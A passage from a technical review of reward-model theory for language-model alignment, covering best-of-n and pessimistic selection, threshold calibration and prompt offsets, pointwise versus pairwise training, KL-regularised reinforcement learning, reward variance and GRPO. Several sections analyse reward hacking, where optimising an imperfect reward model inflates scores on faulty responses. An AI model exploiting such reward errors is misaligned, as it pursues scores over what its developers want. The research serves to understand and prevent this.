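| Phi-3-Mini | OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Phi-3-Mini | GEMMA-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | LLAMA-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Mistral-7B | OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | GEMMA-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| Mistral-7B | LLAMA-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | ARMO-RM | +63.7 | +53.2 |

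The standard errors are about 1 point for Phi-3-Mini and 2 for Mistral-7B. Pessimism clearly helped with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than a single draw. With the two largest reward models, pessimism made little difference or did worse than best-of-n, by 10 points in one case. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β for pessimism but keeps n at 8,192 for best-of-n. With OASST, best-of-n's accuracy rose at first and then declined, so a smaller n would have done better. The experiment is good evidence that pessimism helps when n is too large, but weak evidence that it beats best-of-n with a well-tuned n.

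Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because answers on these tasks are either right or wrong. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, a comparator that draws only from its correct answers makes each of them five times as likely, so C and C_∞ are both 5. Their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal in this case. They expect larger differences when quality comes in degrees, as when a grader assesses a proof as well as its final answer.

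### Why the two analyses disagree

One paper proves that best-of-n is optimal and the other that it is suboptimal, and Adam Block is an author of both. The papers use different objectives and different measures of the reward model's error, and these choices affect which kinds of error the worst case can contain.

For the same mean squared error, four times as many responses can have errors if each error is half as large. For the same pairwise error, only about twice as many responses can be misranked if each is half as far from its true rank. Squared error therefore leaves room for moderate errors on many responses, the kind that hurt best-of-n. For example, an ε of 0.01 allows 1% of responses to have scores inflated by 0.1. Best-of-100 draws at least one of these responses 63% of the time, so it can lose about 0.06 on average, three times the ε√C of a comparator with C = 4. Spreading pairwise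 errors over more responses doesn't allow a larger total error. The loss stays below nδ, and the worst case is as bad for every other method.

Sriraman and Block conclude that the earlier result reflects its assumptions more than a basic flaw in best-of-n. They argue that win rate is often the more natural goal, because people supply comparisons and nobody observes a numerical true reward. They also show that the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse than drawing from the top fraction when the goal is win rate, so each method is best for the goal its designers chose.

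The win-rate result is the relevant one for a chat model that developers evaluate by head-to-head comparisons. It is a poor guide when a few responses could do serious harm, because win rate counts a disastrous response and a dull one as the same loss. Expected reward can reflect the difference only if the reward model's scores do, and the labels contain little information about how good or bad the most extreme responses are.

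### How far to push n

The gains from a larger n shrink quickly even with a perfect reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses normally distributed true rewards, for which the expected reward of the best of n draws is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The actual value is about 1.8 standard deviations at n = 16 and 2.8 at n = 256. This sixteenfold increase in n adds only about one standard deviation but quadruples the bound on the error, ε√n.

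A developer could search for the best n directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect score must eventually lower the true reward. Its method, HedgeTune, searches for sampling parameters that avoid this. In the paper's experiments, this approach significantly outperformed standard best-of-n.

The right amount of caution may also vary by prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that it depends on the distribution of scores near the maximum. When high scores are rare, which they call a light tail, their analysis favours methods like best-of-n that select for the highest score. When many responses score close to the maximum, it favours pessimism. Their method estimates the tail for each prompt and adjusts the selection rule to match. They report improvements over fixed rules on maths, multiple-choice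 and human-preference tasks. The theoretical argument is limited because it compares upper bounds on regret, and the method with the smaller bound need not have the smaller regret.

### When the best response is clearly best

A reward model can have sizeable errors and still choose correctly if the best response is far better than the rest. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) use this to derive a guarantee for choosing the highest-scoring response from a fixed list. Their margin condition limits how often the best response is only slightly preferred to a rival. The share of prompts on which its chance of beating the rival is within t of ½ must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)). At α = ½ this limit shrinks in proportion to t, and as α approaches 1 near-ties disappear.

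Under this condition, they prove that the expected-reward regret is at most a constant times the mean squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). Without the condition, the power in their bound is ⅓. A higher power gives a tighter bound because the error is small.

A more direct argument gives a stronger result. The regret from a wrong choice is at most the combined errors on the two responses involved. The average regret is therefore at most √2 times the root-mean-square error, so it is bounded by a multiple of the mean squared error to the power ½, without any condition. The margin condition improves the power to 1/(2 − α). The proof sets a threshold for the best response's lead in true reward. Prompts with a smaller lead are rare, so they add little regret. On the other prompts, a wrong choice requires combined errors at least as large as the lead, which are rare if the mean squared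 error is small. Choosing the threshold to balance the two contributions gives the improved power.

| α | Power proved by Luo and colleagues | Power from the direct argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Approaching 1 | 1 | 1 |

When close pairs are rare, the direct argument gives the same exponent as the classification bound by Bartlett and his co-authors, with their β equal to α/(1 − α). So clear preferences do help, and they help more than the theorem suggests when α is below 1.

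Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation with two possible responses and about 16,000 training comparisons. They replaced the preference probabilities on 10% to 80% of the comparisons with values between 0.4 and 0.6, and regret rose as that share increased. This rise is expected when nearly random labels replace informative ones, and it doesn't test the predicted powers.

The theorem is harder to apply to language models because its squared error sums the errors on every possible response, and bounding that error requires enough comparisons involving each one. In one of the paper's examples, a response appears in only one comparison, and the error bound worsens in proportion to the size of the dataset. A language model has far too many possible responses for any dataset to cover. Best-of-n therefore still tends to select responses on which the reward model has had little training.

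Drawing more candidates also makes a clear winner less likely. If true rewards are normally distributed, the average lead of the best candidate over the second best falls from about 0.5 standard deviations at n = 16 to 0.3 at n = 256. Choosing the second best instead of the best loses little reward. Large losses come from choosing a poor response with an inflated score, and a clear margin between the top two prevents this only if the inflation is smaller than the gap in true reward between the poor response and the best one.

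## Thresholds and comparisons between prompts

Best-of-n returns a response even when every candidate is bad, so a developer who would rather withhold bad responses needs a threshold. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model as a function that gives higher values to better responses for a fixed prompt. That is enough for best-of-n, but a threshold applies one cut-off to every prompt, so scores must be comparable between prompts.

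### The free offset

Adding an amount c(x) to all of a reward model's scores on prompt x leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, because c(x) cancels within each training pair. More comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot determine c, and held-out accuracy on such pairs does not depend on c.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) explains that one constraint, such as requiring the scores to add up to zero, is enough to fix the scores in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. That works when chains of comparisons connect all the items. Comparisons within prompts never connect responses to different prompts, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves at least 10,000 constants free.

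Suppose 95% and 73% of people would accept the two responses to an easy prompt, and 27% and 5% would accept the two responses to a hard one. In log odds, these shares are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Suppose too that the log odds of preferring one response to the other equal the difference between their values, so the best reward gap is 2 on both prompts. All three reward models in the table have that gap. A decision counts as correct if it matches a randomly chosen person's verdict.

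| Model | Scores, easy prompt | Scores, hard prompt | Accepted at a cut-off of 0 | Correct decisions | Correct at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | −1, −3 | Both easy responses | 84% | 84% |
| B | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | The better response to each prompt | 61% | 61% |
| C | −1, −3 | 3, 1 | Both hard responses | 16% | 50% |

The three models have zero pairwise regret and make the same choices in best-of-n. Threshold error can be large even when pairwise regret is zero, so the calibration function does not bound it. Pairwise training is therefore not consistent for thresholds, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model class.

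Training still produces some offset. The pairwise loss has no gradient with respect to final-layer weights on features that all responses to a prompt share, such as the prompt's subject, so those weights stay near their starting values or shrink under weight decay. The network learns weights for features that vary between responses, such as whether a citation is real, from comparisons within prompts, and applies those weights to every prompt. If bad responses to hard prompts have the same visible faults as bad responses to easy ones, the network may end up close to model A, but a developer can't tell from the pairwise loss whether this has happened. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking calibration and downstream behaviour as well as held-out pairwise accuracy, and only the first two can reveal an offset that is bad for thresholds.

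### Two kinds of calibrated probability

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and training succeeds, a gap of 2 points means that 88% of labellers prefer the higher-scoring response. This calibrated preference probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the offset doesn't affect it. It is 88% on both prompts above, even though most people would accept both responses to the easy prompt and reject both responses to the hard one.

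Setting a threshold requires the probability that a single response is acceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley-Terry score can't be read this way, and recommends adding a calibration layer for uses such as safety gating. The simplest such layer is an increasing function, fitted on labelled responses, that converts scores to probabilities.

A layer whose only input is the score cannot correct the offsets. Model B gives a score of 1 to one response that 95% of people accept and another that 27% accept, so the layer assigns both the average, 61%. It assigns 39% to the other two responses. These probabilities are calibrated, since 61% of the verdicts on the responses scored 1 are favourable, but they don't distinguish the easy prompt from the hard one. For model C, the best increasing function assigns 50% to every response. To do better,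 the layer would have to take the prompt as an input and learn the missing offset from the labels.

### Information that fixes the offset

The most direct remedy is to ask people whether each response is acceptable and train the score on those pointwise labels. With the logistic loss, the score that minimizes the expected loss is the log odds that the response is acceptable, so no arbitrary constant can be added to it.

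A common reference can also make scores comparable between prompts. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* lets annotators reject all the responses to a prompt and gives rejection a fixed score of 0. Each option's probability of being chosen, including rejection, is proportional to e raised to its score. If two responses score 1 and −1, the model predicts that annotators will choose them 67% and 9% of the time and reject both 24% of the time. A response's score is the log of the ratio between its choice probability and the rejection probability, so adding a constant to both responses' scores would change the predictions.

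A positive score then means that annotators are more likely than not to choose the response over rejection. Their standard for accepting a response can vary between prompts, and according to the paper, they will probably be stricter about a factual question than a creative one. A developer who wants the same standard everywhere would have to put it in the annotators' instructions.

The proportion of rejections in the training data also affects the scores. If a developer rebalances a dataset so that rejections rise from a fifth of the records to a third, the paper's formula implies that every score falls by log 2, or 0.69. A response with a true score of 0.5 would then fall below a cut-off of 0. The developer can add the 0.69 back if they know the original proportions.

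In an experiment on film-review sentiment, the method reduced false acceptances by 70% compared with best-of-n. Part of that reduction comes from the option to return nothing, so the figure doesn't isolate the benefit of the new labels. Some existing data contain the necessary signal. Annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark that neither response was valid, but its creators used the label only to filter out those records.

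A reference response to each prompt is a weaker substitute. Subtracting its score removes the offset, but the result only measures whether a response is better than the reference, which may itself be unacceptable.

Reward models can also be trained on comparisons between responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that restricting comparisons to one prompt has no inherent advantage, since a reward model that scores features of the text can learn from any two prompt-response pairs. But if every comparison is within a prompt, the additive constant that their proof does not determine can differ from prompt to prompt.

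If labellers compare the worse easy response with the better hard one, and their preferences again follow the log odds of acceptability, they choose the easy response 88% of the time. Model A predicts exactly this, whereas model B predicts 12% and model C 0.2%. Connecting k prompts takes at least k − 1 such comparisons. The scores then have one unknown constant, shared by all prompts, which tuning the cut-off on some labelled responses accounts for. The difficulty is that labellers may have to say whether a poem is better than an answer about tax law, and it's unclear what that means.

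### One loss for ranking and thresholds

Training on pointwise labels does not necessarily make ranking worse. Agarwal studies bipartite ranking, in which every item is either positive (here, an acceptable response) or negative. The ranking error is the probability that a random positive item scores below a random negative one, with ties counting half.

Let q be the true probability that a response is acceptable and q̂ the model's estimate. Agarwal calls a loss strongly proper if, for some positive λ, the expected loss of predicting q̂ exceeds that of predicting q by at least (λ/2)(q̂ − q)². A small excess then means that q̂ is close to q. The logistic loss has λ = 4 and the squared loss has λ = 8. The hinge loss isn't strongly proper, because the score that minimizes its expected value doesn't determine q.

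As with choosing the best response from a list, a wrong order costs at most the model's combined errors on the two responses. The average cost is therefore limited by the average error, which is at most the square root of the average squared error. For the logistic loss, if a share p of all responses is acceptable, this gives

ranking regret ≤ √(logistic regret / 2) / (p(1 − p))

With a logistic regret of 0.0005 and half of all responses acceptable, the ranking regret is at most 0.06. If only 5% are acceptable, the bound rises to 0.33.

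The same estimates can be used to accept or reject responses by a threshold. Suppose a false acceptance has a penalty of t and a false rejection has a penalty of 1 − t. The best rule is to accept when q exceeds t, and a wrong decision on a response adds |q − t| to the expected penalty. Using q̂ in place of q leads to a wrong decision only if q and q̂ are on opposite sides of t, so the added penalty is at most |q̂ − q|. The average added penalty is at most √(logistic regret / 2), or 0.016 in the example. This bound holds for every t, so a developer who later decides that a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection can move the threshold to 0.9 without retraining.

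Bipartite ranking pools responses to all prompts, which can make a reward model look better at selection than it is. In the two-prompt example, a model that scores both responses to the easy prompt 1 and both responses to the hard prompt 0 orders 84% of acceptable-unacceptable pairs correctly, but it is useless for best-of-n because it gives responses to the same prompt equal scores. Model B always picks the better response to a prompt but orders only 61% of the acceptable-unacceptable pairs correctly. An automated judge's agreement with people can likewise come mostly from differences between prompts.

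The argument behind the bound also applies to pairs of responses to the same prompt. On average, misordering them lowers the probability of acceptance by at most √(2 × logistic regret). But that probability hardly differs between a response that 99% of people accept and one that 99.9% accept, and yes-or-no labels contain little information about which is better. A developer who wants both a good cut-off and good choices among strong responses has reason to train on both yes-or-no labels and pairwise comparisons.

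### Declining to rank close pairs

A reward model can also abstain from ordering two responses. If a wrong order costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the best policy is to abstain whenever the probability of error exceeds c. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means abstaining when the score gap is smaller than log((1 − c)/c), which is 0.85 for c = 0.3. The rule uses only the gap, so it works without knowing the offset. But it cannot replace a threshold, because two excellent responses may have nearly equal scores and two unacceptable ones may have very different scores.

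Mao and colleagues analyse a related rule that abstains when the two inputs are within a distance γ of each other. A linear model whose weights have norm at most W gives such a pair scores that differ by at most Wγ. Such pairs make consistency guarantees useless for restricted model classes, and abstaining on them restores a guarantee. With the hinge loss, the excess abstention loss is at most the excess surrogate loss divided by the smaller of Wγ and 1, once the minimizability gaps are added to both sides. For W = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound multiplies the surrogate excess by 10.

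Their image-ranking experiment suggests that the practical benefit of abstaining is small. With a penalty of 0.1 for abstaining, declining to rank the closest pairs reduced the average loss only from 8.33% to 8.25%, a change smaller than the variation between runs. A wider rule that declined about 59% of pairs raised it to 8.54%. With a penalty of 0.5, the same two rules raised the loss to 11.2% and 32.3%. Abstaining lowers the average loss only if the model's error rate on the excluded pairs is higher than the penalty.

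These results use distance as a stand-in for an uncertain score. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves consistency bounds for rules based on the scores themselves, but in multi-class classification, which is a different task from ordering two responses.

### Fitting rewards or fitting differences

A developer who already has a numerical reward for every response, from human ratings or an automatic grader, can choose whether to train on pairs. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods: value regression, which fits the rewards with a squared loss, and value difference regression, which fits the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt.

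Their main assumption is that the true reward has the form

r*(x, y) = f*(x, y) + b*(x)

where f* belongs to the model class and b* can be any function of the prompt. The data contain N_x prompts with N_a responses each, drawn independently from the reference policy, for a total of N = N_x·N_a noisy rewards. Both methods are judged on selection, so the error measure subtracts each prompt's average from the predicted and true rewards. Given adequate coverage, the square root of this error bounds the expected-reward regret of choosing the highest-scoring response.

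The table gives the main terms of the bounds, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Model class | Fitting rewards | Fitting differences |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | ε + (F² + FR)/N_x + σ²/N | F²/N_x + (FR + σ²)/N |
| Linear, with d features | ε + further misfit terms + σ²d/N + R²α₀²d/N² | σ²d_C/N + R²α_C²d_C/N² |

Here R is the largest possible reward, F is the largest prediction in the class and σ² is the noise variance. The misfit ε is the lowest mean squared error the class can reach on the rewards themselves. It can be large just because the class cannot represent b*, and more data doesn't reduce it. Differencing cancels b*, so ε disappears. For a finite class, differencing also means that the term FR is divided by the total number of responses instead of the number of prompts, which makes it 100 times smaller with 100 responses per prompt.

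The paper's counterexample shows how b* can mislead value regression. Scaled to convenient numbers, it has two prompts and two responses, y and z. Response y is worth 1 more than z on both prompts, but every response to the first prompt gets an extra 6. The reference policy gives y 25% of the time on the first prompt and 75% on the second. The average observed reward is therefore 2.5 for y and 4.5 for z, because z appears more often where rewards are high. If the function class contains only the true values (1 for y, 0 for z) and these averages, value regression selects the averages, because their mean squared error is 6.75, against 18 for the true values. The result is that z is always chosen. Value difference regression selects the true values once the data include both responses to one prompt. A richer class with a separate term for each prompt would also avoid the mistake.

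In the linear case, differencing can make a feature's weight harder to estimate. The constant α₀ grows when a feature direction is poorly represented in the raw data, and α_C grows when it is poorly represented in the differences within prompts. Suppose a model's only feature equals 2 for one response in 100 and 1 for the rest. Every reward helps value regression estimate the feature's weight, but only pairs with exactly one rare response help value difference regression, so α₀² is about 4 and α_C² is about 50. Other examples reverse the comparison, so neither bound is always smaller. Differencing also removes directions that are constant within each prompt, so the number of usable features, d_C, never exceeds d.

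Lee and colleagues show the trade-off in a synthetic experiment with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt. They made informative comparisons rare, so that only about 8% of the variation in true value occurred within prompts. With no prompt effect, value regression had lower regret than differencing by 0.004. Differencing had lower regret by 0.019 at a prompt-effect strength of 0.5, and by 0.25 at a strength of 2. They also mixed the two losses, choosing the weights by cross-validation on held-out differences. The mixture performed nearly as well as the better method except when the data contained no informative comparisons within prompts.

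They then trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations, using 800 prompts and rewards from three existing reward models. On 200 new prompts, each scorer chose from 1,000 responses. With at least 64 labelled responses per training prompt, differencing had lower regret for all three reward models, and with 512 it reduced regret by 10% to 24%. With fewer than 64, it had no consistent advantage.

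Two of the three reward sources were Skywork models, which were trained with only the pairwise loss. That loss doesn't constrain their prompt offsets, which favours a method that ignores offsets. This can't be the whole explanation, since the largest reduction came with the third source, ArmoRM, whose training also used absolute ratings. In a further test on competition mathematics, pairwise training gave higher accuracy, at 16% against 15% with linear scorers and 13% against 10% with small networks. These differences are weak evidence because the test used only 100 problems and one search run per method.

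The assumption about b* is untested for language models. It fails if a prompt changes how much a feature matters and the class cannot represent that change. For example, detail might improve an explanation but worsen a summary. Differencing doesn't remove the resulting error. The paper proves that, without the assumption, no learning method can avoid a regret proportional to √ε in the worst case.

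### When the offset is the signal

Differencing discards b* because b* never changes which response to a prompt is best. But whether a response passes a threshold may depend more on b* than on anything else. In the two-prompt example, the average log odds of acceptability are 2 on the easy prompt and −2 on the hard one, and each response is 1 point from its prompt's average, so b* alone determines all four decisions at a cut-off of 0.

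If a prompt has low ratings because a strict rater happened to grade it, a threshold should ignore that offset, as selection does. If the ratings are low because the language model can't answer the question, the threshold should use the offset. The rewards look the same in both cases, so a developer needs several raters per prompt, or a shared standard, to tell the cases apart. With such labels, the developer could learn the differences between responses from pairs and each prompt's level from pointwise ratings, then add the two to get a score for the threshold.

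## Reinforcement learning: why order alone is not enough

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not affect best-of-n or reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the score gaps between those responses.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is the average score under π minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Consider the policy

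π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. With this in place of the score, the objective becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes π* as a weighted geometric average of the reference policy, with weight 1, and a distribution proportional to e^r, with weight 1/β.

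The formula implies that a lead of Δ points multiplies a response's odds against another by e^(Δ/β). At β = 0.1, a 1-point lead multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. That is the tenth power of the odds that labellers prefer the response under the Bradley-Terry model, which are only e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

This does little harm if every score is within ε of the true reward. Replacing the true reward with the score then changes the objective by at most ε for any policy, so the policy that is best under the scores is at most 2ε worse than the best policy on the true objective. But pairwise training controls errors only on average, over the kinds of responses in the training pairs.

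### A rare response with an inflated score

Suppose the reference policy gives a faulty response a probability of 0.0001, and the reward model scores that response 1 and every other response 0. At β = 0.1, the faulty response has a weight of 0.0001 × 22,026 = 2.2 in the formula, while all the other responses together have a weight of 1. The best policy therefore gives the faulty response a probability of 2.2/3.2, or about 69%.

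Best-of-16 can return this response only if it is among the 16 samples, which happens 0.16% of the time. Pairwise error is also barely affected, because only one pair in 5,000 contains the faulty response. If the response's true reward is 0, like that of the others, the root-mean-square error of the scores is 0.01, but the policy's average score overstates its true reward by 0.69.

The outcome depends sharply on the size of the lead. The policy gives the faulty response a probability of 1.5% if its lead is 0.5, and 99.7% if its lead is 1.5. A response with reference probability p reaches a probability of one half when its lead is about β log(1/p), which is 0.92 here. At the β of 0.01 that Meta used for its smaller Llama 2 models, a lead of about 0.09 standard deviations would be enough to reach one half.

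The formula describes the policy that training would eventually reach, but a real run may stop far short of it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable responses barely change the policy within a fixed training time, because a response's contribution to the update is proportional to its current probability. Their analysis covers one prompt, a simple class of policies and exact gradients without a KL penalty. The probability below which the result holds also shrinks exponentially with training time, so the result offers little protection in long training runs.

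Sampling gives the same protection in practice. If the policy has not yet moved far, a run that draws 16 responses to a prompt in total has the same 0.16% chance as best-of-16 of sampling the faulty response. Errors that recur across prompts are more dangerous. Suppose one response in 10,000, whatever the prompt, contains a phrase that the reward model scores too highly. A run with 1,600 prompts and 16 draws for each would produce the phrase two or three times on average, and a network can apply what it learns from one prompt to the others.

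### Where comparisons are thin

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show that ordinary pairwise training can produce the same kind of error even when its assumptions hold exactly. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, with bounded features and weights. They train the reward model by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the logistic loss, then evaluate the greedy policy, which always gives the highest-scoring response.

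Their first result is favourable. With n comparisons, the error in the learned weights is at most of order √(d/n), up to a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores. The norm they use to measure this error is, apart from a small regularisation term, the root-mean-square error of the predicted score gaps on the pairs in the dataset. The norm can therefore be small even when a predicted gap is badly wrong, if the dataset contains almost no comparisons that test that gap.

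Their counterexample has four responses to one prompt. The table leaves out a third feature, which is 0 for all of them.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 | n − 1 with B |
| B | 1, 0 | −1.0 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | One with B |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 | None |

The many comparisons of A with B reveal the second feature's weight, 0.1. Only the comparison of B with C contains information about the first feature's weight, −1. C is the better response, but B wins that comparison 27% of the time. When B wins, no other comparison offsets the error, so training makes the first weight as large as the bounds allow. A and B then outscore C and D, and the greedy policy loses at least 1 point compared with D.

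The expected loss therefore stays near 0.27 even when n is large. (The theorem's lower bound is 0.1 for every n above 1, but its proof assumes n is above 500.) With 1,000 comparisons, the learned gap between B and C is off by about 2.4 points in the bad case, but this adds only about 0.07 to the error in the data-dependent norm.

This failure depends on the share of informative comparisons shrinking as the dataset grows. If a fixed share of the pairs compared B with C, maximum likelihood would eventually learn the gap between them. A shrinking share is a reasonable assumption for language models, though, because even a larger dataset barely covers many kinds of response.

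Zhu and his co-authors correct the problem with a pessimistic estimate:

1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the set of all weights within the error bound of the fitted ones. With high probability, this set contains the true weights.
3. Value each policy by the lowest average score that any weights in the set give it, relative to a fixed reference point.
4. Choose the policy with the highest such value.

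The method needs a reference point because comparisons show only differences. In the example, C can be the reference point. If the true weights are in the set, the pessimistic values of A and B are at most their true values, −0.9 and −1, while C's value is 0, so the method never chooses A or B. It chooses D once enough comparisons of A with B show that the second weight is positive, and until then it loses at most 0.1 by choosing C. It can choose D even though D never appears in the data, because the dataset covers the feature that distinguishes D from C.

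In general, Zhu and colleagues bound the regret by the error bound times a coverage term, which measures how well the comparisons test the features of the best policy relative to the reference point. For problems with a given level of coverage, no method can beat the resulting rate by more than a constant factor. They also show that splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, preserves these guarantees, although fitting whole rankings gives more precise estimates from large samples.

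The method is hard to apply to a neural network because computing the set of plausible weights is difficult. Their bound for nonlinear rewards also contains a term that remains even with unlimited data. They suggest the penalty for leaving the reference policy serves a similar purpose in practice. It is a crude substitute, because KL divergence depends on how often π_ref produces a response and ignores which features the comparisons tested. In the example, π_ref may well produce mostly A and B, since most of the comparisons involve them. The penalty would then favour the two worst responses.

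### How fast the policy improves

So far, the concern has been the policy that training would eventually reach. Training budgets are limited, and developers often stop after a few passes through the prompts, so a reward model also has to move the policy quickly. The gradient of the average score, with respect to the policy's parameters, is

E[(r(y) − V) ∇ log π(y)]

where V is the average score under the current policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its length is at most the standard deviation of the scores times the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π(y). If the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy actually produces, the gradient is small, even if all the scores are in the right order.

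In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the variance of these scores the reward variance. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order V_r^(−1/3), where V_r is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the score, because a policy that hardly changes can't improve much on either.

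A reward model can rank every response correctly and still have low variance if it gives the common responses nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a model that gets nearly every pair wrong can be fast. The inaccurate model in their proof scores one good response much higher than the rest and misorders the others. Training then shifts probability to the good response, and the time this takes is inversely proportional to that response's initial probability.

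The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose responses A and B are equally good. One reward model gives A a high score and every other response the same low score, and a second reward model does the same for B. A policy that sometimes produces A but practically never produces B learns quickly from the first model and gets almost no signal from the second.

Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, so comparing variances means little unless the reward models share a scale. Scaling up a low-variance model's scores is also a poor remedy, because in practice developers estimate the gradient from a sample of responses, and scaling amplifies the noise in that estimate along with the signal. Razin and his co-authors report that scaling didn't change the pattern in preliminary experiments.

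### Experiments on reward variance

In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on prompts from UltraFeedback. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and labelled the pairs. They trained five reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the initial policy instead of the original dataset. They built a sixth by compressing the gaps in the true reward without changing its order, and put all the rewards on the same scale.

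| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

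Training on the compressed reward, despite its perfect accuracy, raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

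These correlations come from a handful of reward models, and the negative ones are largely due to the compressed reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to learn from. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. The experiment shows that a policy can learn slowly from a perfectly accurate reward, but it is weaker evidence that variance matters more than accuracy among reward models that developers would actually train.

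A second experiment used four public reward models and several initial policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but the true reward didn't rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate. Higher variance makes a policy move faster, but whether that movement is useful depends partly on accuracy. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence.

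High reward variance at the start of training can disappear later. Suppose a policy gives a poor response a probability of 0.80, a mediocre one 0.19 and an excellent one 0.01, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.105. If training can adjust each response separately, the push on a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and this average. That is 0.075 for the mediocre response and 0.009 for the excellent one, so the policy first moves towards the mediocre response. Once that response dominates, most samples have the same reward and progress slows.

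Shang et al. prove that policies can stall near a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time. Wrongly scoring that response 0 could speed up learning, because the policy would no longer be drawn to it. Pairwise accuracy counts this error the same as one that moves the policy towards a bad response.

### Standardising scores within a prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, changes how the size of a score gap matters. For each prompt, it draws a group of G responses from the current policy and converts each score to an advantage:

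A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. The table gives the advantage of the top response in a group of four, with and without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Scores | Mean subtracted only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
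| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.34 |
| 0.900, 0.901, 0.902, 0.903 | 0.0015 | 1.34 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.001 | 0.00075 | 1.73 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO's advantages don't change if a developer shifts the scores for a prompt or multiplies them by a positive constant, and the constants can differ between prompts. The relative spacing of the scores still matters in general, as the first and third rows show. In groups of two, however, the advantages are +1 and −1, so only the order of the scores affects the reward signal. Vojnovic and Yun show that training then favours responses that win pairwise comparisons against the current policy. The natural measure of the reward model in this case is its pairwise accuracy on the current policy's responses.

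For large groups, dividing the score by its standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. The KL penalty is therefore weaker on prompts where the scores are close together, which may be the prompts where the reward model is least useful.

GRPO also uses an estimate of the KL penalty whose gradient differs from that of the usual one. Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, which ignores GRPO's limit on the size of each update, implies that training settles at a policy satisfying

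π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β)

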